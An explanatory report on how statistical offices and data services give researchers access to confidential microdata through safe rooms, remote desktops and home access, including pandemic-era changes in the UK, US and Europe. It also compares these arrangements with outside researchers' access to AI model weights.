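# Secure rooms and remote desktops: how researchers reach confidential data, and what that implies for access to AI model weights

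## What are safe rooms, remote desktops and model weights?

A safe room is a controlled room where approved researchers work on confidential records that they may not take away. A remote desktop lets them work on the records from elsewhere. The programs and data stay on a distant server, and the researcher's own machine receives only the picture of the screen. Statistical offices, tax authorities and health services use both to let outsiders analyse their records without handing over copies. Companies that build AI models have a similar problem with model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Outside researchers want to study the weights, but anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer.

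### Why removing names is not enough

Most official statistics reach the public as totals and averages. These are calculated from microdata, which are records about individual people, households or firms. *A-COMPASS* (2026), a paper on the formal analysis of anonymity, describes the usual layout as a table with one row for each person or company and one column for each attribute, such as age or postal code. Researchers want the rows because totals hide most of what they study. For example, the average wage in a region cannot show whether people who took a training course later earned more than those who did not.

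Deleting the names from a dataset often fails to protect the people in it, because the remaining columns taken together may fit only one person. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) found that date of birth, area of residence, marital status and gender singled out 78.7% of an American population of about 3 million people. It estimated that an attacker with 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans.

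Such figures come from a simple calculation. Suppose each person in a population of *n* has probability *p* of having a certain combination of attributes. The chance that someone with that combination is the only one is (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). If *n* is 3 million and *p* is one in a million, the chance is about 5%. If another column or two of data makes the combination a hundred times rarer, the chance rises to about 97%.

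In a well-known case, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the medical records of William Weld, a governor of Massachusetts, using his postcode, date of birth and gender. Rocher and colleagues calculated that her match had a 77% chance of being right. The chance would have been 99.8% if the file had also listed his number of children.

Some disclosure control specialists and companies have objected that a match is weak evidence when the released file covers only a sample of the population, because the record could belong to a similar person outside the sample. Rocher and colleagues also tested this objection, training their statistical model on 1% samples. Of the records the model rated more than 95% likely to be unique, fewer than 7% on average were not. Sampling gives some protection, but an attacker can tell fairly well which matches to trust.

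Until recently an attacker also needed skill and patience. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do this work with only plain-language instructions. They took the film-rating histories of 1,000 anonymous Netflix users and gave each agent a small part of one user's history, with the stars sometimes off by one and the dates off by up to three weeks. From just two ratings, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right user 79.2% of the time, against 56% to 60% for a purpose-built method from 2008. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 did so 53.3% of the time, but with four or more ratings both models exceeded 93%. In a second test, an agent with web access read 40 anonymous search histories, which the researchers had chosen for their recurring local and personal details. For ten of them, the agent found a name that the researchers could corroborate.

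A data service can make re-identification harder by making records less precise, for example by recording everyone over 80 as 80 or cutting the last digits off a postal code. But the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, warns in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) that re-identification works best on individual records with many finely measured attributes, which are the records researchers most want. sdcTools' *Remote access issues*, a handbook chapter for statistical offices, calls it "simply impossible" to release very detailed microdata outside an office's control without breaching confidentiality. The alternative is to keep the detail and control how the data are used.

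### From job submission to download

Data holders usually control access to confidential data through a secure research environment, a computing system that stores the data and lets approved researchers analyse it without taking it away. British services also call it a trusted research environment or a secure data environment. Researchers can reach the data in about six ways, listed here from most to least controlled.

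Remote job submission keeps the researcher furthest from the data. The researcher reads a description of the dataset, writes a program and sends it in. The service checks the program for commands that would list individual cases, runs it, checks the results and sends them back. Some services supply a fake dataset with the same structure, so that researchers can find their coding errors first. The Luxembourg Income Study has run such a system for more than two decades. But where services offered both remote job submission and sessions in which researchers could see the data, researchers clearly preferred the sessions, according to DRAGoN's *The present and future of confidential microdata access*, the report of a 2021 workshop of data specialists.

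A safe room is a room that the data service runs or approves, where the researcher sees the records and works on them directly with ordinary statistical software. A shared access point offers the same access at another institution. The British example is the SafePod, a metal booth about a third the size of a shipping container, with a biometric lock and security cameras. *Home and remote access* (Ritchie, 2024) counted 21 of them at universities around the UK.

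Institutional access is a remote desktop session from the researcher's own workplace. Denmark's statistical office set up the first such service in 2002. Home access is the same kind of session from a private residence. Ritchie calls institutional access "remote working" and home access "home working", while many services call both "remote access".

Download is the last of the six. The researcher receives a file, usually under a licence that limits its use, and keeps it on their own machine. Some files are open to anyone. After that, the service relies on the licence and on whatever blurring it did beforehand. The six are ordered by how much the service controls, and less control does not necessarily cause more breaches.

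### The Five Safes and output checks

Data services commonly describe these arrangements with the Five Safes, a framework that began at the UK's Office for National Statistics in 2003. It judges access by five questions:

- Safe projects: is this an appropriate, lawful and ethical use of the data?
- Safe people: will these researchers use the data properly?
- Safe settings: does the place of access, including its computers, prevent misuse and mistakes?
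- Safe data: how much could the records themselves give away?
- Safe outputs: could the published results reveal anything about an individual?

The word "safe" misleads people. It names a scale, which *Five Safes* (Desai, Ritchie and Welpton) describes as "a measure, not a state". An arrangement can score low on one question if it scores high enough on the others. *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) shows this trade-off by comparing three versions of one dataset.

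| Control on | Open file | Licensed download | Secure facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | None | Some: online application | High: human review |
| People | None | Some: licence | High: compulsory training |
| Settings | None | Some: online guidance | High: isolated system |
| Outputs | None | None | High: staff review everything |
| Data | Very high: full anonymisation | High: little geographical detail, for example | Minimal: names and other direct identifiers removed |

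The framework does not specify how much control is enough. Green and Ritchie concede that an organisation can use it and still answer all five questions badly, and they call one British government body's claim to be "Five Safes compliant" meaningless.

Safe outputs depend on the output check, a review of results for confidential information before they leave the secure research environment. Results can reveal information about a person even when they contain no individual records. If a village has one dentist, the average income of its dentists is that dentist's income. Two tables that are harmless separately can also reveal someone's information if subtracting one from the other leaves a single person. Researchers who use German official data must therefore state the number of cases behind every figure they want released. For tables of sums in business or tax statistics, they must also supply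 the two largest individual values, since one big firm can account for most of a total. Some services apply fixed thresholds, and others let the checker consider the context. Much of the checking is still manual and slow.

The check is the same wherever the researcher works. It covers files that leave the system, but not what a researcher reads on the screen, remembers or photographs.

### The room usually holds no data

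Early safe rooms were close to the vaults people tend to picture, because the data was stored inside them. According to sdcTools, the statistical office installed the datasets on special computers in the room, disconnected those computers from the internet and blocked their memory-stick ports. Someone who stole a computer could therefore have taken the data too.

Newer rooms give researchers access to data stored elsewhere. The US Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs) are secure laboratories, run by the Census Bureau with universities and other partners, where researchers use federal microdata. According to *The Researcher Handbook* (FSRDC, 2026), researchers pass a badge reader and log in to a remote desktop from a thin client, which is a terminal without a hard drive. All storage and processing happen on Census Bureau servers. The centers hold no files on site that are protected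 by Title 13 or Title 26 of the US Code, which cover census responses and tax information.

Researchers on eligible projects can also connect to the FSRDC computing environment from an approved space at home, according to the Census Bureau's *Secure Remote Access for FSRDC Research*. Newcomers must start their first project at one of the more than 30 secure sites. Most of the Census Bureau's own data qualify for home access, including data mixed with federal tax information. Several other agencies, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the National Center for Health Statistics, don't allow home access to their data.

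Safe rooms and remote desktops differ mainly in where the viewer sits, since the files stay in the same place in both cases. A safe room adds control over who else can see the screen, what equipment is within reach, and which network carries the picture. That control is incomplete, because FSRDC researchers, for example, may keep a mobile phone with them in the laboratory, provided they do not make calls, send messages or go online.

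### Model weights

An AI model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes them little by little until the function reproduces the patterns in its training data. A simple statistical model may have a handful of weights. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) notes that large AI models have billions. A weight commonly takes up two bytes, so a model with 100 billion weights fills about 200 gigabytes, and one with a trillion fills about two terabytes. Storing each weight less precisely shrinks the file. Two terabytes takes a long time to send over a slow connection, but it fits on a portable drive.

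A developer can hand over that file or keep it and answer queries. Brännvall and colleagues stress that a recipient can copy and examine the file without limit and the developer can never withdraw it, whereas the developer keeps control of a query service and can shut it off. Data services face much the same choice between offering a download and providing a secure research environment.

Access to a model can range from sending it queries to having the whole file of weights, and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this range into three levels. With black-box access, which is what most outside evaluators get, a researcher sends queries and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. This can reveal a good deal, but no one can try every possible input, and a model that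 fails a dangerous task may be unable to do it or may only have needed a different prompt.

Grey-box access adds some internal values. The researcher might see the probability the model gave to each possible next word, and so estimate how likely a rare answer is without asking the same question thousands of times. Charnock and colleagues also include fine-tuning at this level, meaning further training of the model on the researcher's own examples. White-box access opens up the rest of the model. Researchers can read and alter its activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing an input. They can use gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would change its output, and they can fine-tune the model towards any objective they choose. With these tools they can look for capabilities or hidden behaviour that don't show up in its answers to questions.

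Researchers can have white-box access without possessing the model's weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that the weights can stay on the developer's servers while researchers work through a software interface, or that researchers can come to the developer's premises. This is similar to how FSRDCs provide access to census data. They also warn that someone with enough activations and gradients might reconstruct parts of the model, so the results that leave the system need monitoring here too.

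If approved researchers can work on confidential census and tax records from a room at home, can they work on the weights of a frontier AI model there too? The risks differ, because reading one record off a screen is already a breach of confidence, while a screenful of weights is too small a part of the model to be useful. A complete copy of the weights, however, gives a thief everything the model can do.

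## Why did data services keep researchers in secure rooms for so long?

The first secure rooms widened access, because most researchers previously had no way to see confidential records. Around 2000, remote desktops made it possible for researchers to see the same records from their own workplaces. A few statistical offices switched almost at once, while others kept their rooms for another twenty years. Some of those that waited had legal reasons, but the law does not explain all of the delay.

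### The first research data centres

American economists asked for regional data centres thirty years before they got one. In 1964 an advisory committee of the American Economic Association discussed placing full sets of census data tapes at universities, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Research at the Center for Economic Studies and the Research Data Centers* (2007). The idea stalled because of confidentiality law and the cost of preparing complete and correct files.

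The alternative, having agency staff run the analysis for researchers, was slow. In 1965 the Harvard economist Zvi Griliches began a project to match a survey of industrial research with the census of manufacturing. Only Census Bureau employees could access the records, so they did the matching, ran the regressions and reviewed the results before sending them to him. The project took ten years to reach a final draft. As late as 1980, the economist F. M. Scherer complained in a leading textbook that data worth tens of millions of dollars "lie unanalyzed in Census Bureau files".

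The Bureau opened its Center for Economic Studies in 1982, at its headquarters near Washington. Outsiders could work there on records of individual businesses after taking an oath of confidentiality, or they could send in programs for the staff to run. Nobody could see the data anywhere else until 1994, when the Bureau opened a pilot room in its Boston regional office. The grant record for that project, *Expanding access to census data*, shows the Bureau was already considering universities as later sites. Carnegie Mellon got a room in 1997, Berkeley and UCLA in 1999, and Duke in 2000. Health agencies began to offer their data through the network in the mid-2000s (Mulrow 2018, *Initiatives to Modernize the Federal Statistical System*). By 2019 the network had 31 centres.

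Denmark's statistical office set up workstations for researchers on its own premises in 1986. Two people used them that year and 71 in 1997. In Britain, researchers had to visit an Office for National Statistics (ONS) office in Newport, London or Titchfield to use the ONS's Virtual Microdata Laboratory. Canada, Italy and the Netherlands also set up research data centres, according to sdcTools.

Germany's federal statistical office opened a centre later, in 2001, and the statistical offices of the German states (Länder) opened a joint one with 16 sites in March 2002. Zühlke, Zwick and colleagues (2005) explain in *The research data centres of the Federal Statistical Office* that researchers themselves had asked for this. Business records are hard to anonymise without ruining them, so in the late 1990s economists proposed going to the data instead.

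### Where the law made the place matter

In Germany, secure rooms served a legal purpose that researchers' promises of good behaviour could not. From 1981 the statistical offices could give outsiders only "absolutely anonymised" records, altered so heavily that nobody could identify anyone. The offices hardly ever released any because the standard was so strict. An amendment in 1987 lowered the standard for scientists to "de facto" anonymity, which means that identifying someone would take an unreasonable amount of time, money and labour.

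Whether a file meets that standard depends on where someone uses it. A researcher can match the file against other information at a university but can hardly do so at a workstation inside a statistical office, so the same file might be legally anonymous in the secure room and not outside it. Zühlke and colleagues point out that the offices could therefore leave more detail in the records they showed on their own premises.

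American census law deals more with who uses confidential data than with where they use it. Title 13 of the US Code lets the Census Bureau take on outsiders, including employees of private organisations, if they swear to keep the data confidential, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data*. The physical rules came mainly from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Most of the Bureau's business data contain federal tax information, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Secure Research Facilities* explains that the Bureau's research centres must therefore meet IRS requirements for physical and information security.

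In 1999, a routine IRS review of the Census Bureau's safeguards raised concerns that threatened the Bureau's own use of tax data, which it needed to produce basic business statistics. Some research projects had to stop. After difficult negotiations, the two agencies agreed on the U.S. Census Bureau's *Criteria for the Review and Approval of Census Projects* (2000), and the IRS began to review every research project that would use tax data. An office that depends on another agency's data has good reason not to experiment with new kinds of access, since a mistake could jeopardise far more than one research programme.

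Still, the tax rules did not permanently rule out remote access. The Census Bureau now allows home access to some data that include tax information. The IRS also offers remote access to its own data through laptops that it issues and configures, according to NSF's *Access Modality*, a list of how each federal agency gives researchers access to data.

### Promises and caution

Some offices were stricter than the law required. Danish law allowed authorities to disclose personal data widely for scientific purposes, but Statistics Denmark refused to hand over any records from which someone might identify a person or firm (Borchsenius 2005, *New developments in the Danish system for access to micro data*). The office wanted people to be certain that their information would not reach anyone unauthorised, and it judged that the risk of "irreparable damage" to official statistics outweighed researchers'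 convenience.

Data services had reason to worry about privacy, since statistics depend on people answering questions. Some researchers attributed part of the drop in responses to the 1990 US census to privacy concerns. But a promise to keep records inside the office doesn't require researchers to be there too. Statistics Denmark kept its promise when it moved to remote desktops, because the records stayed on its servers.

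British government departments had a different reason for caution. The laws that let them share data with researchers generally do not require them to, so an official has to choose to share it. Ritchie (2024), in *Data holder perspectives*, argues that officials have more to lose from a scandal than they can gain from good research, and that the usual procedure makes this worse because the default is to do nothing until someone proves that sharing is safe.

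The senior officials Ritchie interviewed worried that researchers would produce incompetent analysis, publish tables that revealed confidential details, or embarrass the department with findings it had not been warned about. They did not dispute that accredited facilities were technically secure, but a locked room does little to prevent any of these problems. The interviews are only indirect evidence about earlier decades. Ritchie, who advocates wider access, also sought out officials who had managed to change their organisations, and more reluctant colleagues might have answered differently.

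### The services that went remote early

Before the late 1990s, few offices could have offered secure, interactive remote sessions. Statistics Denmark was among the first to try. Under a 2001 agreement with the research ministry and researchers, it set up a special unit to make access easier and cheaper. It gave researchers password tokens and let them connect to dedicated servers from their workplaces. Borchsenius, who ran the office's research services, dates the start of remote access to 2001, while Statistics Denmark's *Access to micro data* gives 2000 and some later accounts say 2002.

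The office began cautiously, authorising institutions rather than individuals, reserving the right to make unannounced visits, and withholding some datasets, especially those about firms. In June 2005 it began to allow access from home under certain conditions, fifteen years before most services considered it. By August it had authorised 132 research groups with more than 300 active researchers, and only a few business datasets remained off limits. The office removed names and similar identifiers but did not otherwise blur the records, so researchers saw them much as they appeared in the national registers.

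Papers from 2005 describe the same approach in Sweden and the Netherlands. sdcTools reports that people saw travel to the statistical office as a serious problem even in a country as small as the Netherlands.

Academic organisations were the first to offer remote access in the US and Britain. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, had a remote data enclave before anything similar existed in Britain, according to Welpton in *Celebrating 10 years of secure remote access in the UK*. In 2009 the UK's Economic and Social Research Council paid the UK Data Archive to build one, which is now the UK Data Service's SecureLab. Welpton, who helped to set it up, talked Catherine Robinson of Swansea University through the first live connection by telephone in August 2011. Until then, she had needed to drive to the ONS office in Newport to use the data.

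Academic services could offer remote access more easily because they existed to supply data to researchers. Ritchie notes that SecureLab and SAIL, a databank at Swansea University, offered it from the start for that reason. People who take part in academic surveys have also usually agreed to let other researchers use their answers. A statistical office collects information mainly to produce statistics, often under legal compulsion, and has more to lose if the public stops trusting it.

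Robinson used the same data through both services. SecureLab had loaded the data and work from her ONS account before she logged in, and she could now use from Swansea what she could previously use only in Newport. The sensitivity of the records therefore cannot explain why one service required a visit and the other did not.

ONS introduced remote access before 2020, but only from approved organisations, and by March 2020 just four had signed the necessary agreement. When the pandemic began, ONS told researchers that access from home was "not usually permitted because of data security concerns".

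*White Paper on Remote Access to Sensitive Data* (Bishop, Broeder and colleagues, 2022) found that access elsewhere in Europe had grown mainly through physical rooms over the previous five years. It attributed this to limited resources and differences in how countries had implemented EU data protection law. It cites France's secure data centre, CASD, which began with on-site access only and was starting to introduce remote desktops.

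### Sending in programs

Remote job submission also saved researchers the trip. Statistics Denmark accepted programs from researchers between 1993 and 2000, then replaced this with direct access. The US National Center for Health Statistics kept a more automated version for longer. Its user guide, *Remote Access*, archived in 2012, describes a system called ANDRE that worked by email.

Researchers could use it from any computer at any hour, but they had to work within tight limits:

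- ANDRE accepted only programs written for SAS and SUDAAN, two statistics packages. Anyone who needed Stata or SPSS had to come to the centre.
- It did not allow macros, which are reusable blocks of code, or certain standard procedures.
- It stopped any program that tried to write to the hard drive, so researchers could not save a cleaned-up dataset for the next job.
- Each job had at most an hour to run. Researchers could submit only one at a time, and the system deleted any others without telling them.
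- Results over five megabytes might not arrive.

ANDRE also hid figures that might reveal something about an individual. Sometimes it had to hide harmless figures too, so that nobody could work out the sensitive ones by subtraction.

These limits made exploratory work difficult. Researchers usually try many models before they settle on one, and each attempt meant another email. Where staff did the checking, this also made more work for the office. sdcTools points out that an office cannot know in advance which results a researcher will keep, so it has to check everything. Automation saves that labour but makes the rules cruder, because an automated system has to block a risky procedure for everyone, even in cases where staff could judge it harmless.

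Job submission therefore suited researchers who already knew what they wanted to calculate, but those who had to look at the records to find errors or decide how to analyse them still needed a secure room.

### Safety or habit?

The simplest defence of secure rooms is that they were safer because services had more control over who could see the screen. But the services that kept rooms did not have good evidence of how much this control mattered. Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023) write in *How Does Data Access Shape Science* that the American model "guarantees maximum security", but they measured the model's effect on research and did not count breaches.

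The evidence for early remote access was also thin. Borchsenius reported no severe violation of the rules in Denmark's first four years of remote access. The office logged and checked the results it emailed to researchers, so it might have caught someone trying to take out individual records that way. But it probably would not have known if a researcher had let a friend look at the screen.

Data services probably kept researchers in secure rooms more because of law and caution than because of a careful comparison of risks. Denmark offered detailed register data remotely in 2001, while Britain and the US still required secure rooms for data that were no more revealing. US agencies' rules still differ. According to NSF's list, the Bureau of Economic Analysis allows access from home, the Bureau of Labor Statistics requires an approved location at the researcher's institution, and the Energy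 Information Administration requires a visit to its headquarters. Differences in the data explain some of this variation, but probably not all of it.

The American rooms also stayed in use after they lost one of their original purposes, protecting files stored on site. In the early 2000s they still held confidential data, including backups. By 2018 the centres connected to central data servers instead, but researchers still had to come in. In 2019 the Census Bureau began to let a few researchers connect from elsewhere, but only for projects without tax data.

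That exception suggests that the tax rules mattered a good deal in the US, as the definition of anonymity did in Germany. Habit is a better explanation for ONS, since researchers could already reach its data remotely through another service. The rooms may well have been somewhat safer, but nobody had shown that the added safety justified their cost.

### What the rooms cost

For researchers, the main drawback of secure rooms was the time they took. Welpton recalls setting an alarm for five in the morning to catch a train, and says that researchers had to book visits in advance and that each took half a day or more. They paid for the travel out of their research grants. Scheduled visits suited statistical work poorly, because people often run an analysis, think about it for a few days and then want to change one line of code.

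The American network cost more than $7 million a year to run as of 2021, not counting rent or construction of the rooms. Host institutions covered part of this by charging research projects laboratory fees.

Nagaraj and Tranchero estimated how distance affected research by following 10,060 empirical economists and comparing those whose institution gained a centre with similar economists elsewhere. A centre on campus raised the use of its data in published papers by an amount equal to 116% to 118% of the sample average. Economists who gained a centre also published about 18% more papers in leading journals. Those without one could have travelled to another city or found a co-author with access, but evidently many did not.

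Some of this effect came from hearing about the data rather than from saving a journey. Economists near a centre also cited more research based on its data, even if they never used the data themselves. The estimate therefore does not measure how much remote access would have achieved. Still, it shows that a formally open system can exclude people in practice, especially researchers at less prestigious institutions with less money.

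## What happened when the rooms closed in 2020, and what has lasted?

Secure rooms closed in March 2020 because of Covid-19, and researchers who depended on them lost access to their data. Data services had to either let the research stop or allow people to connect from home, which most had previously refused. Some allowed it within weeks, while others made researchers wait for the rooms to reopen. Services that already ran remote desktops generally acted faster, but they still needed permission from data owners, the bodies that decide who may use each dataset and from where.

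### Services that already had remote desktops

The UK Data Service had little to change because its researchers already used SecureLab by remote desktop, from approved computers at their universities. In mid-March the service got data owners to agree that its own staff could process data at home. According to its *COVID-19*, the service allowed researchers to work from home the following week, but only if the data owner agreed and the researcher met extra conditions.

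There were nine such conditions for SecureLab data, and the University of Westminster's *Working with special licence and secure lab data at home* describes some of them. Researchers had to install all recommended security updates on their home and work computers, and to have taken a security course in the past year. They also had to connect to their approved computer at the university through a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts the connection. They then worked on that computer as before, but from home.

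The service also had to move its training online, since new researchers could not qualify without it. At the first online session, in early April, two presenters covered the material in three hours. ONS later moved its training online too.

France's CASD was in a similar position. Its *Confidential Data and Covid-19* shows that researchers at universities and research centres were already connecting remotely when the lockdown began, although Bishop and colleagues described CASD's remote desktops as only just starting. The researchers used portable equipment that they could take home. Unlike Statistics Netherlands, whose rules already allowed home access, CASD needed an exceptional authorisation for the lockdown, because its researchers were permitted to connect only from their workplaces.

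Researchers could reach the most detailed records of Germany's Institute for Employment Research only from a safe room in Nuremberg or at a partner institution. When these rooms closed, researchers had to use less detailed files or send in programs for others to run. One partner room, at the social science data archive ICPSR in Michigan, reopened for one person per day. That room also contained the access point for CASD's data, so researchers using French, German and ICPSR records all competed for the same daily place.

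Remote desktops did not guarantee normal service. According to ADR UK (2020), a partnership that helps researchers use government records, the Welsh databank SAIL had the technology for researchers to keep working, but it gave priority to work for the government and the health service and warned of delays and staff sickness.

### ONS and Scotland

ONS ran remote desktops too, but few organisations had signed up for them. It closed its safe rooms and allowed temporary home access for high-priority projects first. In December it was still extending this access to other projects, judging their applications on purpose, urgency and timescales.

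The Scottish Government was more hesitant about home access. In *Covid-19* (2020), a notice to researchers dated 24 March, it generally refused such access but offered to consider temporary exceptions. It would take into account the type of data, the data owners' views, the public benefit of finishing the research within three months, and any deadlines or shortage of money. It also stopped accepting new requests for data unless the research concerned Covid-19, because its analysts had more urgent work.

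Researchers then needed a formal change to each project's approval. Staff at eDRIS, the Scottish service that arranges access to health and administrative data, requested it from whichever of two privacy panels had approved the project. Some projects got permission very quickly and others took longer. In ADR UK's *Access to secure data during the Covid-19 pandemic* (November 2020), two researchers described working successfully from home. Yet in December ADR UK was still telling eDRIS users that they could not access data while staff asked data owners about temporary arrangements. That notice may have been out of date, or it may have applied only to projects whose data owners had not yet agreed.

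### Services that waited for the rooms to reopen

The Northern Ireland Statistics and Research Agency (NISRA) closed its room in Belfast on 16 March 2020 and did not replace it with remote access. It later let researchers return in small numbers, then closed the room again on 14 October because of local restrictions.

NISRA's *Reopening of RSU Secure Environment in Colby House for Researchers* shows how little access this gave them. Researchers had to book at least a day ahead and could request a full day or a two-and-a-half-hour slot, but neither was guaranteed. Staff came in voluntarily to supervise. The agency advised researchers to write as much of their code as possible at home, without the data, and to leave the room as soon as they finished. It acknowledged that the closure had delayed research projects. The room now opens five days a week, and staff still supervise researchers at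 all times, according to NISRA's *Accredited Researcher Process*.

GESIS, a German social science institute, kept its safe room in Cologne closed for about two years. It was working on a connection that would let researchers in a British safe room use German data and vice versa, but both ends were in closed rooms that researchers could not enter. Wiltshire, Voronin and Lichtwardt (2022), in *Tested connections between partners with live data and researcher projects*, report that staff and visitors could not enter to run tests until early spring 2022. Staff had to cancel earlier test dates because key people caught Covid-19.

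GESIS moved to remote desktops well after the emergency. *Balancing the demand for open data* describes a service that still relied on its own safe room and on access points in partner institutions' rooms. By 2026, GESIS's *Secure Data Center* was offering a remote desktop for €250 per project, which covers four weeks of access for up to two people and two rounds of output checks. GESIS suggests using three weeks for analysis and the fourth for revisions before publication.

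HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, has kept its secure room. Researchers have used its Datalab in Stratford, east London, since 2011, and can do so only on set days and during set hours. In a research strategy published in August 2025, HMRC (2025) considered but rejected building more rooms around the country, because they would be expensive and slow to build and would offer little that remote access could not. It planned instead to work out by March 2026 whether it could offer remote access through the cloud, and to introduce it after that if feasible. In July 2026, HMRC still described the Datalab as a physical facility and told applicants that it could not help with their travel costs.

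### The American centres

The Census Bureau already had a small pilot of home access when the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs) closed or cut their capacity. It expanded the pilot in June 2020, according to WiscRDC's *Virtual Access during COVID* (2020), a notice from the Wisconsin centre. Only researchers with existing projects could apply, and they needed approval from the agency responsible for the data. They took extra training, agreed to random audits and had to reproduce the laboratory's physical restrictions at home.

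Many researchers still had to wait for a seat. At a March 2021 webinar, Amy O'Hara, director of the centre at Georgetown University, said it was operating at 25% of its usual capacity. The summary in ODISSEI's *Understanding and addressing the social impact of COVID-19 through Open Data Infrastructure* (2021) calls the lack of remote access "a significant burden during the pandemic".

Home access has since become a regular part of the FSRDC programme, but the agencies that supply the data decide whether to take part. A list that the Census Bureau last revised in April 2025 names two partners that allow it, the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. Besides the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the National Center for Health Statistics, four bodies refuse:

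- Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality
- Equal Employment Opportunity Commission
- Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration
- Federal Reserve Board's Microeconomic Surveys Unit

A project qualifies for work from home only if every dataset in it does. A researcher with two projects may therefore be able to work on one at home but have to visit the laboratory for the other. Project approval doesn't automatically cover everyone on the team.

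Newcomers can apply for home access once they have started their first project in a laboratory, if their institution is a partner in the network or they have made other arrangements, such as paying for a seat. They must pass a check on the rules and choose one workspace at home, which an administrator inspects by video at least once a year. If they move house, they lose home access until the Census Bureau approves the new workspace.

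### Health data from the office

The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) refuses home access, but it has built a system for institutional access. Its research rooms closed at the height of the pandemic, and in 2022 it was testing a "virtual data enclave", a remote desktop service for its restricted data. Neil Russell, who ran the rooms, had other reasons for wanting one, including the distance some researchers had to travel. Researchers in New Mexico, which had no research data centre, had to go to Texas, Colorado or Utah, according to FedScoop's *National Center for Health Statistics targeting fall launch of virtual data enclave*.

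Researchers can connect to the NCHS Virtual Data Enclave only from an approved location, their employer's premises, and the employer must sign an agreement on how its researchers will protect the data (Russell, 2024, *NCHS Virtual Data Enclave (VDE)*). FedScoop had reported that researchers would be able to connect from wherever they were. They do not need the background investigation required for the physical rooms, but they pay the same fees.

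The rollout was slow. In March 2024 the enclave had five active projects, four from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the centre's parent agency, and one from the Food and Drug Administration. Russell planned to bring in researchers from outside the federal government by late spring. Capacity was one constraint. In 2022 he had approval for only ten virtual machines, which he said "seems ridiculous".

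By June 2026 researchers had an established way to apply for access through the enclave. CDC's *Agency Forms Undergoing Paperwork Reduction Act Review* (2026) lists a separate data use agreement for people who will work through it. That month the Standard Application Process Portal (2026), the government's system for requesting confidential data, recorded an application to use the enclave for records from a national health and nutrition survey. However, CDC's *Location of Access* tells researchers that they must use a physical centre. That page is probably out of date, but a researcher who relied on it would not learn about the enclave.

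### How ONS decides where people can work

ONS has made home access one of three access levels. Researchers on Level 1 projects must use a safe room or a shared access point such as a SafePod. Level 2 also allows access from the researcher's institution, and Level 3 adds access from home. Data owners set the conditions for their own datasets, and a project takes the level of its most restricted dataset.

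The researcher's employer also needs an agreement with ONS, called Assured Organisational Connectivity. Some agreements cover only the employer's offices, and others also cover home access. The table shows the least restrictive place where a researcher can work under ONS's published rules.

| Project level | Employer has no agreement | Agreement covers offices | Agreement also covers homes |
|---|---|---|---|
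| Level 1 | Safe room or SafePod | Safe room or SafePod | Safe room or SafePod |
| Level 2 | Safe room or SafePod | Office | Office |
| Level 3 | Safe room or SafePod | Office | Home |

Suppose an economist is studying how investment affects wages, using a wage survey and a business survey. Because both surveys are at Level 3 and her university's agreement covers home access, she can work at home. She then needs a third dataset, on company ownership, which the data owner has restricted to Level 1. Once ONS adds it, the whole project becomes Level 1, and she has to travel to a safe room or SafePod even to look at the wage survey. If she drops the third dataset but moves to a university whose agreement covers only offices, she can use the two surveys from her new office but not from home.

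Because of this rule, projects that combine many sources are the least likely to qualify for home access. If four in five datasets allowed it and their owners decided independently, only 41% of projects with four datasets would qualify (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). In practice the decisions are probably not independent, since one department may own several datasets. But linking records from different departments is one of the main reasons to build these services, and each department added is another owner that can require researchers to work in a secure room.

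Researchers who qualify for home access must use their employer's computer and VPN, and connect from the home address they have registered with ONS.

### Temporary permission and the data owners' veto

In Britain, every service that introduced home access during the pandemic still offered it when Ritchie reviewed them in 2024. But at ONS, eDRIS and OpenSafely (a health data service that runs researchers' code), the arrangements were "strictly speaking, temporary". Only the Scottish Government had said it intended to return to safe rooms.

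Services had obtained the permissions as temporary exceptions. The Scottish Government, for example, had offered exceptions that would last until "normal service" resumed. Data owners could agree to this quickly because they were not committing themselves to a permanent change. Making home access permanent would have required someone to accept the risk openly, and Ritchie found no explicit statements from the services that had changed their policies about how they had rebalanced risks and controls. ONS had explained informally that commitments from employers made up for its weaker control over where researchers worked, but it had not yet put this in a risk review.

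ONS has since gone further by treating home access as an ordinary access level in its published rules. The owner of each dataset still decides whether to allow it.

Data owners kept this veto because the services usually hold the data on the owners' behalf. All the British services outside health that Ritchie examined accepted that the official responsible for releasing a dataset could decide where researchers used it. This is reasonable because the department that collected the records knows what it promised the people in them and will take much of the blame if something goes wrong. A department that was overruled might also stop supplying data.

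But data owners can refuse without showing that home access is dangerous. Ritchie reports that it is often unclear whether an owner must justify a restriction or the service must argue for more access. Researchers complain that applying for home access project by project takes time and makes planning hard.

Ritchie proposes that accredited services should allow home access within the UK by default. Data owners could still ask for something stricter, but they would have to provide evidence for it. He expects them to adapt because, in his experience, they quickly get used to whatever is normal. His case depends partly on remote access being as safe as he believes, and the evidence for that is limited. But the evidence for the present default is not strong either, and owners who must give reasons for a restriction are more likely to notice when it is no longer needed.

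### How much more productive are researchers at home?

The two Scottish researchers interviewed in November 2020 show most clearly what home access changed. Ben Matthews, a criminologist at the University of Edinburgh, often ran statistical models that took four hours or more in a safe room several miles from his usual workplace, which was hard to combine with meetings. David Henderson, of Edinburgh Napier University, already had institutional access, but he lived in the Highlands and went to Edinburgh once a fortnight to use it. If he ran out of time for a small correction, it had to wait two weeks. From home, both could fit the analysis around their other work.

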